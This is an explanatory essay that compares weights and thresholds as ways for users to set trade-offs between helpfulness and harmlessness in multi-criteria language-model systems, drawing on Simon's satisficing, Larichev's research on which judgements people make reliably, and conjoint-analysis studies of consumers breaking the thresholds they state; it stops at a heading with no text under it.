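# Thresholds or weights: how users tell a multi-criteria AI system what they want, and what it costs them

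## What weights and thresholds each ask of a user

Multi-criteria decision-making is the study of choices in which options are judged on several criteria and none is best on all of them. Economists and operations researchers have studied such choices since at least the 1950s. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, now face the same problem. They want responses to be helpful, harmless and brief, but these qualities conflict. For example, the most complete answer to a question about poisons is not the safest or the shortest.

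Each such quality is a criterion. To measure one, developers train a reward model, a program that reads a prompt and a response and scores the response on that criterion. With two reward models, each response gets two scores, and someone has to decide what to do when the most helpful response scores badly on harmlessness.

A user can settle a trade-off between two criteria with weights, which state how much a point on one criterion counts against a point on the other. Or the user can set a threshold, a level that is good enough on one criterion, and the system picks the response that does best on the other criterion among those that reach the threshold. Each method takes a number or two, but they require different knowledge and can lead to different responses from the same list.

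### The weighted sum

The newest methods for serving several criteria at once still start from weights. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write the user's weights into the prompt as an instruction, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train a single model to follow it. One test prompt was a request for animals to hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added a reminder about licences and local law, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refused.

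*MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small extra model for each criterion. The user's weights determine how much each small model influences the choice of the next word. *MATO* (2026) starts with the user's weights, then shifts weight towards whichever criterion is lagging as the response grows. A setting limits how far the weights may drift from what the user asked for.

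Underneath is the same formula. If r₁(y), …, rₙ(y) are the scores of a response y on n criteria, and w₁, …, wₙ are weights that are not negative and add up to 1, the total is

U(y) = w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y)

and the system looks for the response with the highest total. A gain on one criterion can always make up for a loss on another, at a fixed rate. This is compensation, and it is the whole content of a weight: with weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, the user has agreed to give up two points of helpfulness for three of harmlessness, anywhere on the scale.

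Suppose a system has three candidate responses to a prompt. A is a full answer with no caution, B is a partial answer with some caution, and C is a refusal.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total at 0.6 / 0.4 | Total after tripling the harmlessness scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 12.0 |

B is Pareto-optimal because each of the other two beats it on one criterion and loses to it on the other. Many people would want B, but no weights rank it first. If w is the weight on helpfulness, A's total is 10w and C's is 10(1 − w), so the higher of the two is always at least 5. B's total is 4w + 5(1 − w), or 5 − w, which reaches 5 only when w is 0, and at that point C has 10. A user who wants B can raise w from 0 to 1, and the system will switch from C to A without ever choosing B.

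(This holds for a system that picks the response with the highest total. Many systems sample instead. In the formula that Carleton and colleagues start from, the probability of a response is its probability under the original model, multiplied by an exponential of the weighted sum. If the original model finds A, B and C equally likely, the weights are equal and the exponential is taken of the plain sum, B comes up about 23% of the time. It is still the least likely of the three.)

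Inferring the weights from the user's choices instead of asking for them does not help either. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, recommend inference in general. They argue that direct questions assume a person understands the model and knows how its parameters affect the result, which they call "too demanding" for real decisions. To check whether any weights fit a person's comparisons, they use a linear programme that finds the weights under which every preferred option wins by a margin of at least ε, with ε as large as possible. For a user who ranks B above both A and C, the best attainable ε is −0.5, at equal weights. Because this margin is negative, no weighted sum fits her comparisons. The remedy they cite is to show her which statements she could withdraw to make the rest consistent, which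 is odd because her preference was already coherent.

Their framework can avoid this problem by passing each criterion's score through its own curve before applying the weights. If the curve for harmlessness maps 0 to 0, 5 to 9 and 10 to 10, B's total at equal weights is 6.5, against 5 for each of the others. But somebody then has to supply a curve as well as the weights.

### The threshold rule

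With a threshold, the user gets B in one step. The rule is to maximise r₁(y) subject to r₂(y) ≥ t₂, …, rₙ(y) ≥ tₙ. If helpfulness is the criterion to maximise and the harmlessness threshold is 4, the rule excludes A and selects B over C because B is more helpful.

In 1955 Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, argued against the assumption that people compare all their options on one scale and take the best. His example was a person comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige, which have no common denominator. Economists usually assumed that such a person could rank every combination of these values against every other. Simon replied that people do not in general have "a set of weights for comparing the components of a multiple pay-off". They may instead have an aspiration level for each component, and he proposed to call a result satisfactory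 when every component reaches its level. A year later he described organisms as "satisficing" rather than optimising, as theory had assumed.

Simon was mostly concerned with the labour of choosing. He tried the approach on two chess positions and estimated that a search for a clearly good move, as opposed to the best one, cut some 10²⁴ lines of play to fewer than a hundred. That people lack weights but have aspiration levels he took from what he called "casual empiricism"; he ran no experiment on it. (Oleg Larichev, a decision researcher, later reviewed which judgements of this kind people make reliably.)

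His rule is also looser than the one above. It accepts the first option that meets every threshold, so with a single threshold on harmlessness it would take C if C came first. The version that alignment researchers use adds a criterion to maximise among the options that pass. SITAlign, which applies thresholds while a language model writes, works this way. The user then also has to say which criterion to maximise.

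Weights and thresholds require a user to choose the same number of values. With five criteria, the user chooses four weights, and the fifth follows because they must add up to 1. Under the threshold rule, the user chooses four levels and names the criterion that has none. If thresholds are easier, it must be because each level is easier to choose than a weight.

### Units

A weight has meaning only relative to the units of the scores. Suppose a developer replaces the harmlessness model with one that ranks responses identically but gives scores three times as large. B becomes (4, 15) and C becomes (0, 30). The user's weights are still 0.6 and 0.4, but C, the refusal, now wins. For A to win again, she would have to put more than 0.75 on helpfulness, and to restore her original trade-off between the two criteria, she would need weights of about 0.82 and 0.18. Her wishes and the responses haven't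 changed, and she couldn't have known from "60% helpful" that its meaning depended on the units of a program she has never seen.

Researchers face this problem in their own training runs. Lee and colleagues repeatedly search for the weightings on which their model currently performs worst. They reasoned that a criterion with numerically larger rewards would dominate this search, so they replaced the raw scores there with something close to each response's rank in its batch. The language model still trains on the raw weighted scores.

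A threshold also depends on the units, but it is easier to convert. On the tripled scale, 4 becomes 12, and B still wins. Each criterion's threshold can be converted separately, and this works for any rescaling that keeps the responses in the same order, even one that stretches the bottom of the scale and squeezes the top. New weights can correct for a change of units but generally not for an uneven rescaling, as the curve that made B win shows. Someone still has to convert the threshold, because a user who keeps saying 4 on the tripled scale has in effect lowered her standard to 1.33 on the original one.

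Even with fixed units, weights are hard to connect to behaviour. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) describe a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, enters weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and finds that the model behaves differently from what she intended. They propose a small collection of models, chosen so that for any weights at least one of them comes close to the best attainable total. Users who cannot name their weights could then pick from a menu of presets without entering numbers. But the menu would still leave out B, as a weighted sum does, because every model on it is the best for some weights and B is not the best for any.

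A user's choice of weights sometimes barely matters. When Lee and colleagues trained a summariser to write good summaries that were faithful to the post, the reward models for the two criteria scored responses almost independently, so there was little trade-off for a user to adjust.

### What a threshold costs

A threshold rejects a response that narrowly misses it, however good the response is otherwise. If a fourth response, D, scores (9, 3.9), it misses the harmlessness threshold by a tenth of a point, so the rule discards it and returns B, which is five points less helpful. Almost nobody would want that, especially if the difference between 3.9 and 4 is just noise in the reward model's scores. The weighted sum sensibly picks D, which scores 6.96 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, more than any of the others.

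The same thing happens above the threshold, where further harmlessness has no effect on the choice. If C were a better refusal that scored (3.9, 10) because it pointed the user to real help, the rule would still return B because B is a tenth of a point more helpful.

Users can also set thresholds that no response meets. At a harmlessness threshold of 11, no response passes and the rule gives no answer. Simon suggested that people in this situation either lower their aspirations as satisfactory options prove hard to find or look for more options. A language model can look for more options by writing more candidates. Lowering the threshold needs more care, since it may be the limit the user least wanted to move.

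Engineers have another remedy, the reference point, which lists one aspiration level for each criterion. *An Ontology of Preference-Based Multi-objective Metaheuristics* (Li, Yevseyeva and colleagues, 2016), a review of optimisation methods that take account of preferences, explains that if no solution reaches the point, the nearest one counts as the best. Suppose a user asks for 8 on both criteria, which none of the three responses offers. She gets B, because it lies at a distance of 5 from (8, 8) and the others lie at 8.2. But a distance adds up shortfalls on different criteria, so the choice again depends on the units. If the harmlessness scale is multiplied by four, the point becomes (8, 32) and the nearest response is C.

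To avoid all this, a user would have to know what is attainable before she sets her thresholds, which is the hardest part of using them. Simon worked out the problem for a person selling a house, who sets a minimum price each day and accepts the highest offer above it. Applying the minimum is easy, but choosing the best one requires nearly complete information about future offers, because it equals what the seller can expect to get if she does not sell that day and sets her later minimums optimally. Simon supposed that real sellers start high and adjust as offers come in. A language model user who has seen no responses or scores is like a seller who has not yet received an offer, except that she also doesn't know the scale on which responses are scored. Li and colleagues report that people usually find it difficult to give a precise reference point, and that some methods therefore accept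 a vague range.

Rewards-in-Context, an earlier method that Lee and colleagues used for comparison, takes a target score for each criterion in the prompt, so someone has to know the range of each reward model's scores. The method did well under the reward models it had trained on, but its scores collapsed when Lee and colleagues rescored its responses with different ones. A target score is not quite a threshold, but both are numbers on a reward model's scale, and either may reflect that particular model more than it reflects harmlessness.

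### Every response, or the average

"Harmlessness at least 4" could mean that every response must score at least 4, or only that the average must. A system that answers with A 60% of the time and with C 40% of the time has average scores of (6, 4). It meets the threshold on average and beats B on helpfulness by two points, but it gives most of its users a response that scores 0 on harmlessness.

Simon required every possible outcome of a choice to be satisfactory, which is the stricter reading. Which reading is appropriate depends largely on whether good responses can make up for bad ones. If the score measures a slightly curt tone, a mixture of very polite and rather blunt responses may be fine, and insisting on B is wasteful because tossing a coin between A and C gives (5, 5) on average, at least as good as B on both criteria. If a score of 0 means instructions that injure someone, refusing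 other people does not make up for it. A user who names a threshold probably means the stricter reading, but optimisers often work with the average because it is much easier to handle.

### How an optimiser turns a threshold into a weight

The standard tool for an average threshold is the Lagrange multiplier, written λ. In place of "maximise helpfulness subject to harmlessness of at least 4", the optimiser maximises

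helpfulness + λ × (harmlessness − 4)

and adjusts λ until the threshold just holds. It can begin at λ = 0, where harmlessness counts for nothing and A wins every time. The average harmlessness is 0, which is too low, so λ goes up. At λ = 2, A comes to 2, B to 6 and C to 12, so C wins every time, with more harmlessness than the threshold requires, and λ goes down again. It settles at λ = 1. There A and C tie at 6, B has 5, and a mixture of 60% A and 40% C meets the threshold exactly.

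A λ of 1 is the same as equal weights, so the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness remains. The user set a threshold of 4, and the optimiser calculated that with these responses each point of harmlessness gained means a point of helpfulness lost, then applied that rate without her input. A threshold spares her from choosing the rate, but this is also its danger, because she never sees it. She could be shown it, since λ is the rate at which helpfulness falls as the threshold gets slightly stricter. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 lowers the best attainable helpfulness from 6 to 5. With the impossible threshold of 11, λ grows without bound and the system refuses every time.

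People also do this by hand. Carleton and colleagues want to keep a steered model within a chosen distance of the original. They advise strengthening the steering for higher rewards, then looking for a penalty multiplier that keeps the distance under the limit.

### When the two come to the same thing

Weights and thresholds can reach the same outcomes if the set of attainable outcomes is convex, meaning that every pair of scores on the straight line between two attainable pairs is also attainable. Each Pareto-optimal outcome then has the highest weighted total for some choice of weights, and for each attainable threshold there is generally a λ that meets it. Average scores form a convex set whenever the system can mix its responses at random, as in the example with A and C.

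The equivalence fails if the set is not convex. Three separate responses to one prompt, with no mixing allowed, form such a set, and B lies below the line joining the other two. Lee and colleagues state that, in general, training on a weighted sum yields only "supported" Pareto-optimal solutions, those that score highest under some choice of weights. A Lagrange multiplier has the same limit. No value of λ makes B the winner, so an optimiser that enforces a per-response threshold through λ alone will miss B, even though the threshold rule selects it.

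How often real systems have such dents is an empirical question. In the hunting example, equal weights did produce an intermediate response, an answer with a reminder about licences. A trained network also can't mix its responses in every possible way, so even its averages may not form a convex set.

Convexity lets weights and thresholds reach the same outcomes, but it does not make them equally good as instructions. The outcome (6, 4), a mixture of A and C, corresponds to equal weights, but so does every other mixture of the two, because A and C tie at those weights. With a weight of 0.51 on helpfulness, the system always answers with A, and with 0.49 it always answers with C. A user adjusting the weights would struggle to get (6, 4), while a user who asks for "at least 4 on average" gets it immediately.

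Which weight matches a given threshold also depends on the options available. Suppose that on a second prompt the full answer scores (20, 0) and the refusal (0, 10). To average 4 on harmlessness there, the system has to give up two points of helpfulness for each point of harmlessness gained, so λ is 2. A user with equal weights would not accept that trade, and would get the full answer every time. If the two prompts are equally common and the threshold applies to the average over both, the optimiser refuses 80% of the time on the first prompt, where gaining harmlessness sacrifices less helpfulness, and never on the second.

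## Larichev's review of which judgements people can make reliably

Whether people can name a level more reliably than a weight is a psychological question. Oleg Larichev, who led a group of Russian decision researchers in the 1980s and 1990s, approached such questions by breaking each method into the small judgements a person must make to use it, then checking what psychologists had already found about each judgement. This meant he didn't have to test every method from scratch.

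Larichev (1987), in *New Directions in Multicriteria Decision Making Research*, listed twelve of these elementary operations. Some concern the criteria, such as ranking them by importance, while others concern values on a criterion or whole options. He graded an operation as complex if studies showed that people often contradicted themselves or fell back on simplified strategies, such as ignoring some of the criteria. He graded it as admissible if people did it routinely, or if they made few contradictions while using a demanding strategy. If nobody had studied an operation, he graded it as uncertain and guessed by analogy what studies would show.

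Larichev classed assigning weights to criteria as complex, because people often contradict themselves when they do it. He judged the weighted-sum method invalid because it needs these weights. He also faulted an interactive method by Geoffrion and Dyer, in which people state how large a change on one criterion would equal a given change on another.

Larichev's explanation began with short-term memory, which holds about seven items. Comparing options on many criteria soon exceeds that limit, but the overload is hard to see because people simplify the problem. He therefore wanted researchers to check three things together: whether a person's choices are transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C), whether they are stable, and how complex a rule she uses. Consistency alone would be weak evidence that she can weigh many criteria, since someone who looks only at brevity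 can also choose consistently.

### The grade for naming a threshold

Naming a satisfactory value on a single criterion, which is what a threshold asks of a user, has its own row in the 1987 table. The grade in that row is illegible in the archived scan, so Larichev's verdict is uncertain and the best evidence for it is indirect. In 1988 he gave a talk in Yalta, which appeared in a volume edited by Lewandowski and Volkovich (1991), *Multiobjective Problems of Mathematical Programming*. It dealt with interactive procedures, in which a computer proposes a solution, the person responds and the computer solves the problem again. He reported that the procedures that use only "correct" operations all search for satisfactory values. He must therefore have thought that people could name such values reasonably well. (One of his two examples was STEM, which he had helped to invent.)

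There may have been little research behind this view. Moshkovich, Mechitov and Olson, in *Verbal Decision Analysis*, describe a version of the review that covered 23 operations and list those that research had shown to be admissible. People can rank criteria by importance, compare values qualitatively on one or two criteria, and judge probabilities qualitatively. Naming a satisfactory value isn't on the list. Some other operations, which they do not name, are "expected to be admissible" but lack enough research, and setting thresholds is probably one of these.

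Larichev had further arguments for satisfactory values. He observed that people begin by wanting the best on every criterion and become realistic only after they have seen what is feasible. Procedures that search for satisfactory values let them explore one criterion at a time. This partly solves the problem of Simon's house seller, who cannot set a good minimum price before any offers arrive. The first threshold can be poor if the user sees what it does and changes it, but a user who enters a threshold once on a settings page doesn't get that chance.

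Larichev also wanted procedures in which a random error by the user would not remove the feasible solutions from consideration, and six of the 19 he compared did not meet this requirement. Hard thresholds have the same weakness. In the earlier example with a full answer (A), a partial answer (B) and a refusal (C), a user who types 6 instead of 4 as the harmlessness threshold gets the refusal.

### How stated weights go wrong

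The weights people give depend on how they are asked. *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation* (Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg, 2012) reviews the main methods. In direct rating, a person scores each criterion from 0 to 100, and the analyst rescales the scores to add up to 1. In point allocation, the person divides 100 points among the criteria. A study cited in the review found that direct rating gives more repeatable answers, apparently because people allocating points must also keep track of how many are left. The instruction "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" is point allocation, but with two criteria the remainder is obvious, so the problem should matter only for longer lists.

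In the SMART method, the least important criterion gets 10 points and the person rates the others relative to it, with no upper limit. If there are two criteria and she gives harmlessness 30 points one day and 50 the next, its weight goes from 0.75 to 0.83. Trade-off questions ask how much she would give up on one criterion to bring another from its worst level to its best. They tend to put more weight on the most important criterion than direct rating does. They also take more work, and Riabacke and colleagues count at least four judgements for five criteria, or 20 if the analyst wants a full consistency check.

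Even the way a developer lists the criteria can affect the weights users give. Weber and colleagues found in 1988 that people give a criterion more total weight when it is split into parts. A developer who replaces "harmlessness" with "gives no dangerous instructions" and "insults nobody" may raise the weight users put on harmlessness, though their wishes have not changed.

The best-documented error is failing to adjust weights correctly for range, the distance between the worst and best levels on a criterion. Many methods rescale each criterion so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, so a weight has to reflect the value of the whole range. Suppose a user cares equally about a point of helpfulness and a point of harmlessness. If the candidate responses run from 0 to 10 on both, her weights should be equal. If they run only from 8 to 10 on harmlessness, her weights should be about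 0.83 for helpfulness and 0.17 for harmlessness. If she still gives equal weights, each point of harmlessness counts five times as much as a point of helpfulness.

In the experiments that Riabacke and colleagues review, people often adjust their weights too little when a criterion's range changes. One explanation they cite is that people start from a general idea of how important the criterion is, based on past experience, and then adjust it for the range. A user who thinks "safety matters a lot" would then give harmlessness a high weight even when every candidate is nearly harmless.

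### Swing questions and rankings

Analysts who work with weights can reply that much of the trouble comes from asking how "important" a criterion is, which has no definite meaning until one knows the range between its worst and best levels. Swing weighting includes that range in the question. The person imagines an option that is at its worst on every criterion and says which criterion she would most like to move to its best level. That criterion gets 100 points, and she rates the same worst-to-best improvement on each of the others relative to it. For a chat assistant, she would imagine a response that is both useless and dangerous, and say whether she would first make it helpful or safe.

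This question is better, but it does not remove the error. Riabacke and colleagues report that people still fail to adjust properly when the method states the ranges explicitly, and that no method had yet passed the test in experiments. Larichev would also judge the two parts of the swing question differently. Saying which swing matters more is a qualitative comparison across two criteria, which he lists as admissible. Saying that the second swing is worth 60 points out of 100 is a numerical estimate, which his group found much harder for people.

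With ranking-based weights, the person only ranks the criteria, and a formula converts the ranking into numbers. The best-known formula, the rank-order centroid, averages all the weightings that agree with the ranking. This gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 for two criteria, and about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 for three. Larichev accepts that people can rank criteria reliably, so his objection to the weighted sum does not apply to this version of it. However, a user who finds helpfulness slightly more important than harmlessness gets the same weights as one who finds it vastly more important. Riabacke and colleagues also make this criticism: people often know that some differences in importance are larger than others, and that knowledge is lost when they only give a ranking.

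A more basic objection to Larichev's verdict is that he graded what people put into a method, and contradictory inputs need not produce bad choices. With A, B and C, any weight above 0.5 on helpfulness selects A, so a user who says 0.6 on Monday and 0.9 on Friday contradicts herself but gets the same response both times. Thresholds have some slack too, since any harmlessness threshold above 0 and up to 5 selects B. A fair comparison of the two would measure how often errors change the choice and how much worse the new choice is. Larichev (1992), in *Cognitive validity in design of decision‐aiding techniques*, concentrated on the user's side of the method because validation against outcomes is difficult, which is understandable but leaves the practical damage from bad weights unmeasured.

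### Judging whole responses

A user could avoid both kinds of number by comparing examples. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume that this takes less effort than stating a model's parameters. They had 30 people choose between mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each criterion. They assumed that a slow choice meant the two contracts were close in value. They report that models that also used these timings matched people's preferences better.

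Larichev was less optimistic. He graded the comparison of two options on several criteria as complex, and Moshkovich and colleagues describe such comparisons as highly unstable. This is compatible with the more optimistic view, since a task can be easier than stating weights and still be unreliable. Larichev made an exception for everyday goods. He argued that people choosing them have an overall image of each option, often richer than any list of scores, and he thought comparisons of such images were probably admissible. The exception seems to fit chat assistants when users read both responses, because they then have an image of each, which they wouldn't get from two rows of reward scores.

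### Words in place of numbers

Larichev and Moshkovich worked for two decades on the mismatch between formal decision models and the way people think. They developed verbal decision analysis, in which each criterion has a few levels described in words and people say only which of two things they prefer. Moshkovich and colleagues report that experts assessing job applicants agreed with each other much more closely when they used such verbal scales than when they used a scale from 1 to 10.

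One of its methods, ZAPROS, works with options that are ideal except for a single fault. Suppose responses can be fully, partly or not at all helpful; safe, borderline or dangerous; and short, medium or long. The user compares the faults in pairs, which might produce this ranking:

| Rank | Only fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Medium length |
| 3 | Partly helpful |
| 4 | Long |
| 5 | Borderline |
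| 6 | Not helpful |
| 7 | Dangerous |

ZAPROS compares two real responses by replacing each level with its rank, sorting each response's ranks and comparing them position by position. A full, borderline, long answer has ranks 1, 4 and 5. A partial, safe answer of medium length has 1, 2 and 3, so it is ranked higher. A short, safe refusal has 1, 1 and 6. It is better than the partial answer in the second position and worse in the third, so the method leaves the two unranked. A user who wants the system to choose between them would have to say more.

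The questions are easy, but there are many of them. With these three criteria, there are up to 12 comparisons between faults on different criteria. ZAPROS then repeats comparisons with the other criteria at their worst levels, to check that the user's preferences do not depend on those levels. It also uses some answers to check others and asks her to reconsider any that conflict.

ZAPROS still allows compensation. The partial answer above beat the full one because its safety and length made up for its lower helpfulness. So although Larichev rejected numerical weights, he did not turn to thresholds alone, and his group put much of its effort into trade-offs without numbers. But a threshold would fit easily on a verbal scale. A user can ask for "nothing worse than borderline" without knowing any reward scores, provided somebody has worked out which scores count as borderline.

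### Thresholds set under strain

Larichev reports an experiment that bears directly on whether thresholds come naturally to people. Subjects assigned options to classes, and when the same problem had four classes instead of two, they simplified their strategies considerably and began to treat some of the criteria as constraints. Larichev regarded these constraints as a crude way to cope with the extra load.

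The constraints look more like a shortcut than a preference, which weakens them as evidence for thresholds, even though the subjects adopted them without being told to. The criteria were the same with two classes as with four, so if the constraints had expressed what the subjects wanted, they should have appeared in the easier two-class task too. This is not conclusive, because sorting into more classes requires more boundaries, which may suggest cut-offs in a way that choosing a single best option does not.

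Larichev's position was awkward because he treated simplified strategies as a sign that a task was too hard, yet favoured procedures built on satisfactory values. The two views can be partly reconciled. In an interactive procedure, a person names one level at a time, the computer works out the consequences, and she can change her mind. The overloaded subjects, by contrast, had to choose their constraints and apply them in their heads, with no display of what they were discarding.

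People turn to constraints when they are overloaded, which suggests that constraints take little effort. That is still useful for someone designing a chat assistant to know, but low effort does not make the answer accurate. A user who sets a harmlessness threshold because she is tired of weighing criteria may not stand by it when she sees a very helpful response that falls just short.

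## Consumers who break the thresholds they state

Market researchers have asked people for thresholds since at least the 1980s, and they can check the answers against what the same people choose afterwards. Many use conjoint analysis, a survey method that measures how buyers trade off a product's criteria. A respondent rates invented products, such as credit cards with different fees, or chooses between them. She doesn't have to state any weights, because a statistical model estimates how much each level of each criterion contributed to her answers.

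Some surveys start by asking which levels of each criterion are "completely unacceptable", because this reduces the number of possible products to ask about. Four criteria with four levels each give 256 combinations. If the respondent rules out one level of each criterion, only 81 are left, and the interviewer can skip the questions about the other 175.

In *Completely Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Bansal, 1988), respondents marked levels they found unacceptable and then judged whole products, some of which contained those levels. They often ignored their earlier answers, though the wording of the instructions made a difference. *The Influence of Attribute Cutoffs on Consumers' Choices of a Functional Food* (Ding, Veeman and Adamowicz, 2010) reviews this work and reports that people were less likely to break a threshold on a criterion that was important to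 them. Sawtooth Software, whose conjoint program includes a question about unacceptable levels, advises customers to avoid it because respondents are "too willing to discard levels".

The question can still save work, because Sawtooth's program leaves the rejected levels out of the rest of the interview. *An Examination of the Use of Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis* (Mehta, Moore and Pavia, 1992) compared eliminating every product that had an unacceptable level with giving that level a low value, which a product could make up for elsewhere. Giving it a low value predicted people's preferences better than elimination did, and about as well as a model that ignored the question.

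### Gorillas and canola oil

Two later surveys show how often people break their thresholds. *Should all choices count?* (2009) surveyed 419 tourists who had come to Rwanda to see mountain gorillas. Each tourist looked at nine cards, each offering two treks and the option of taking neither. The treks differed in group size, length, chances of seeing other wildlife, the share of revenue going to local communities, and price above the current $375 fee. The tourists also stated thresholds for all of these except wildlife.

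| Threshold | Tourists who broke it at least once | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price increase | 194 | 46% |
| Lowest community share | 190 | 45% |
| Longest trek | 82 | 20% |
| Shortest trek | 79 | 19% |
| Largest group | 76 | 18% |

One explanation is that people discover what they want as they go through the cards, so a threshold stated at the start is out of date by the end. To test this, the researchers asked half the tourists for their thresholds before the cards and half afterwards. The order made no significant difference, and about half of those asked afterwards named a maximum price increase below one they had just accepted.

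The options on the cards explain more. Every trek cost at least $25 more than the current fee, so a tourist who would accept no increase could keep to that threshold only by giving up the gorillas she had flown to Rwanda to see. Nobody in the sample ever chose "neither". A third of the tourists reportedly wanted no increase, and they would make up about 140 of the 194 who broke their price threshold. (That third may be wrong. The published breakdown of price thresholds implies an average of about $67, but the paper gives the average as $95.)

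Ding and colleagues asked 1,009 Canadians for their thresholds before showing them bottles of canola oil. Each person then made six choices, each between two oils and buying nothing. In about a quarter of the choices, the person took an oil that broke one of her thresholds. (The paper gives a total of 1,644 such choices out of 6,054, but its counts for the separate thresholds add up to only 1,473.)

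Consumers broke some thresholds much more often than others. About 390 people said they would not buy genetically modified (GM) food, and they bought a GM oil in only 4% of their choices. The 336 who said they bought only Canadian oil chose an American one 15% of the time. People who said they would pay at most $2.49 a litre paid more in 57% of their choices. These rates depend partly on what was for sale, since when both oils cost more than someone's price threshold, they had to break it or buy no oil. Even allowing for that, "no GM" seems to have been closer to a real prohibition than "at most $2.49".

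Respondents in both surveys paid no money, so a tourist who ticks a $200 increase on a card may be ignoring the price because she will never pay it. If so, her stated threshold is accurate and she chose wrongly on the card. A broken threshold is therefore evidence that two answers conflict, but not of which one to believe.

### A threshold as a penalty

Swait (2001), in *A non-compensatory choice model incorporating attribute cutoffs*, argued that people may treat their thresholds as soft. They can break one, but the option becomes less attractive to them when they do. In the notation used earlier, with wᵢ for the weight on criterion i, xᵢ for the option's level and tᵢ for the threshold, the model is

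U = Σ wᵢxᵢ − Σ pᵢ × max(0, tᵢ − xᵢ)

The first sum is the weighted total. The second subtracts a penalty pᵢ for each unit by which the option falls short of the threshold. For a maximum, such as a price limit, the shortfall is the amount above it. The score reduces to the weighted total when every pᵢ is zero, and a large enough pᵢ makes the threshold behave like a hard one.

Suppose someone renting a car says she needs at least five seats. A seat is worth 1 point to her, each dollar of the daily price costs 0.1 points, and the penalty is 2 points for each missing seat. A five-seat car costs $60 a day, so its total is 5 − 6 = −1. Her choice then depends on the price of a four-seat car:

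| Price of the four-seat car | Weights only | Soft threshold | Hard threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55 | Five seats | Five seats | Five seats |
| $40 | Four seats | Five seats | Five seats |
| $25 | Four seats | Four seats | Five seats |

At $25 the smaller car totals 4 − 2.5 − 2 = −0.5, so a low enough price overrides her threshold. Without the penalty she would switch at any price below $50, but with it she switches only below $30. The fifth seat is worth $10 to her by its weight alone and $30 once she makes it a requirement.

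Swait tested his penalty model on an experiment about rental cars. *Development and estimation of a semi-compensatory model incorporating multinomial and ordered-response thresholds* (Kaplan, Shiftan and Bekhor, 2010) lists the experiment's criteria as rental agency, fuel-return policy, price and size. The penalty model outperformed a two-stage model in which people first eliminate options and then compare the rest.

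The penalty would also be less harsh on response D in the earlier example, which was very helpful but scored 3.9 on harmlessness when the user had asked for 4. D would lose only a tenth of the penalty for a full point. But the model needs weights and penalties as well as thresholds, so it is more complicated than either method alone. The respondent states only the thresholds, and researchers estimate the rest from choices. They usually estimate one set of penalties for the whole sample, so they can't use the model to determine how firm one person's threshold is.

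Ding and colleagues fitted a version of this model to the canola choices, with a fixed penalty for any violation. A GM label lowered an oil's utility by 0.28 points for everybody and by another 1.93 for people who had said they would not buy GM food. The model therefore predicts that someone choosing between a GM oil and an otherwise identical oil with no GM label would pick the GM one about 43% of the time if they had not stated such a threshold, and about 10% of the time if they had. Adding the thresholds clearly improved the model's fit, so they were informative even though people sometimes broke them.

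A strong dislike of GM food can make a person both state the threshold and avoid the oil, so the penalty is not purely the effect of having a threshold. Ding and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by predicting thresholds from characteristics such as age, region and education and using the predictions in place of people's answers. They found some evidence that the stated thresholds are confounded in this way.

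In the gorilla survey's raw data, a higher price appeared to make a trek more attractive, which is implausible. When a tourist had chosen a trek that cost at least 75% more than their price threshold, the researchers changed the choice to "no trip". After this change, higher prices made treks less attractive, and each dollar above the threshold lowered a trek's utility about eleven times as much as a dollar below it. This result is partly circular, because the researchers had overruled choices that contradicted the thresholds before measuring how much the thresholds mattered.

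A system can also infer people's thresholds instead of asking for them. Dubey, Cats and colleagues (2021), in *A Multinomial Probit Model with Choquet Integral and Attribute Cut-offs*, worry that people misreport their thresholds, so they estimate the thresholds from choices along with the rest of the model. They applied the method to New Yorkers' choices of on-demand transport. But an inferred threshold only describes how people have behaved, so it cannot restrain someone who wants to behave differently.

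### Thresholds that move with the options

People also change their thresholds with the situation. Huber and Klein (1991) found in *Adapting Cutoffs to the Choice Environment* that people set stricter thresholds when the information about a criterion was more reliable. This makes sense because a strict threshold on a noisy score rejects many good options by accident. A user who knows that a reward model is often wrong by a point or two should set a lower minimum harmlessness score than one who thinks it is exact, unless accepting a harmful response would be much worse than rejecting a good one.

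People also set stricter thresholds when criteria tended to go together than when they conflicted. A high harmlessness threshold excludes almost none of the most helpful responses if the safest responses are also the most helpful, but it excludes the most helpful ones if the two criteria conflict. Huber and Klein found, however, that people made this adjustment only when they were told directly how the criteria were related, not when they had to work it out from a set of options.

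This is a problem for a chat assistant that relies on users learning from the responses they see. Users may read dozens of responses without noticing how much helpfulness they lose for each extra point of harmlessness, so it would be better to display that loss beside the setting. A threshold someone chose while asking about recipes may also be wrong when she asks about medicines, because the trade-off between the criteria is different.

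One alternative is to limit how many options pass. *A Theory of Cutoff Formation Under Imperfect Information* distinguishes level cut-offs, which set a minimum score, from quota cut-offs, which fix how many options go forward for closer evaluation. In the earlier example, a user could ask the system to keep the two safest responses and give her the more helpful of them. The system would then choose B, the partial answer, over C, the refusal, and she wouldn't need to know the scale of the scores. But some options always pass a quota, so if every candidate is dangerous, the system still gives her one of the two least dangerous.

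### When people do screen

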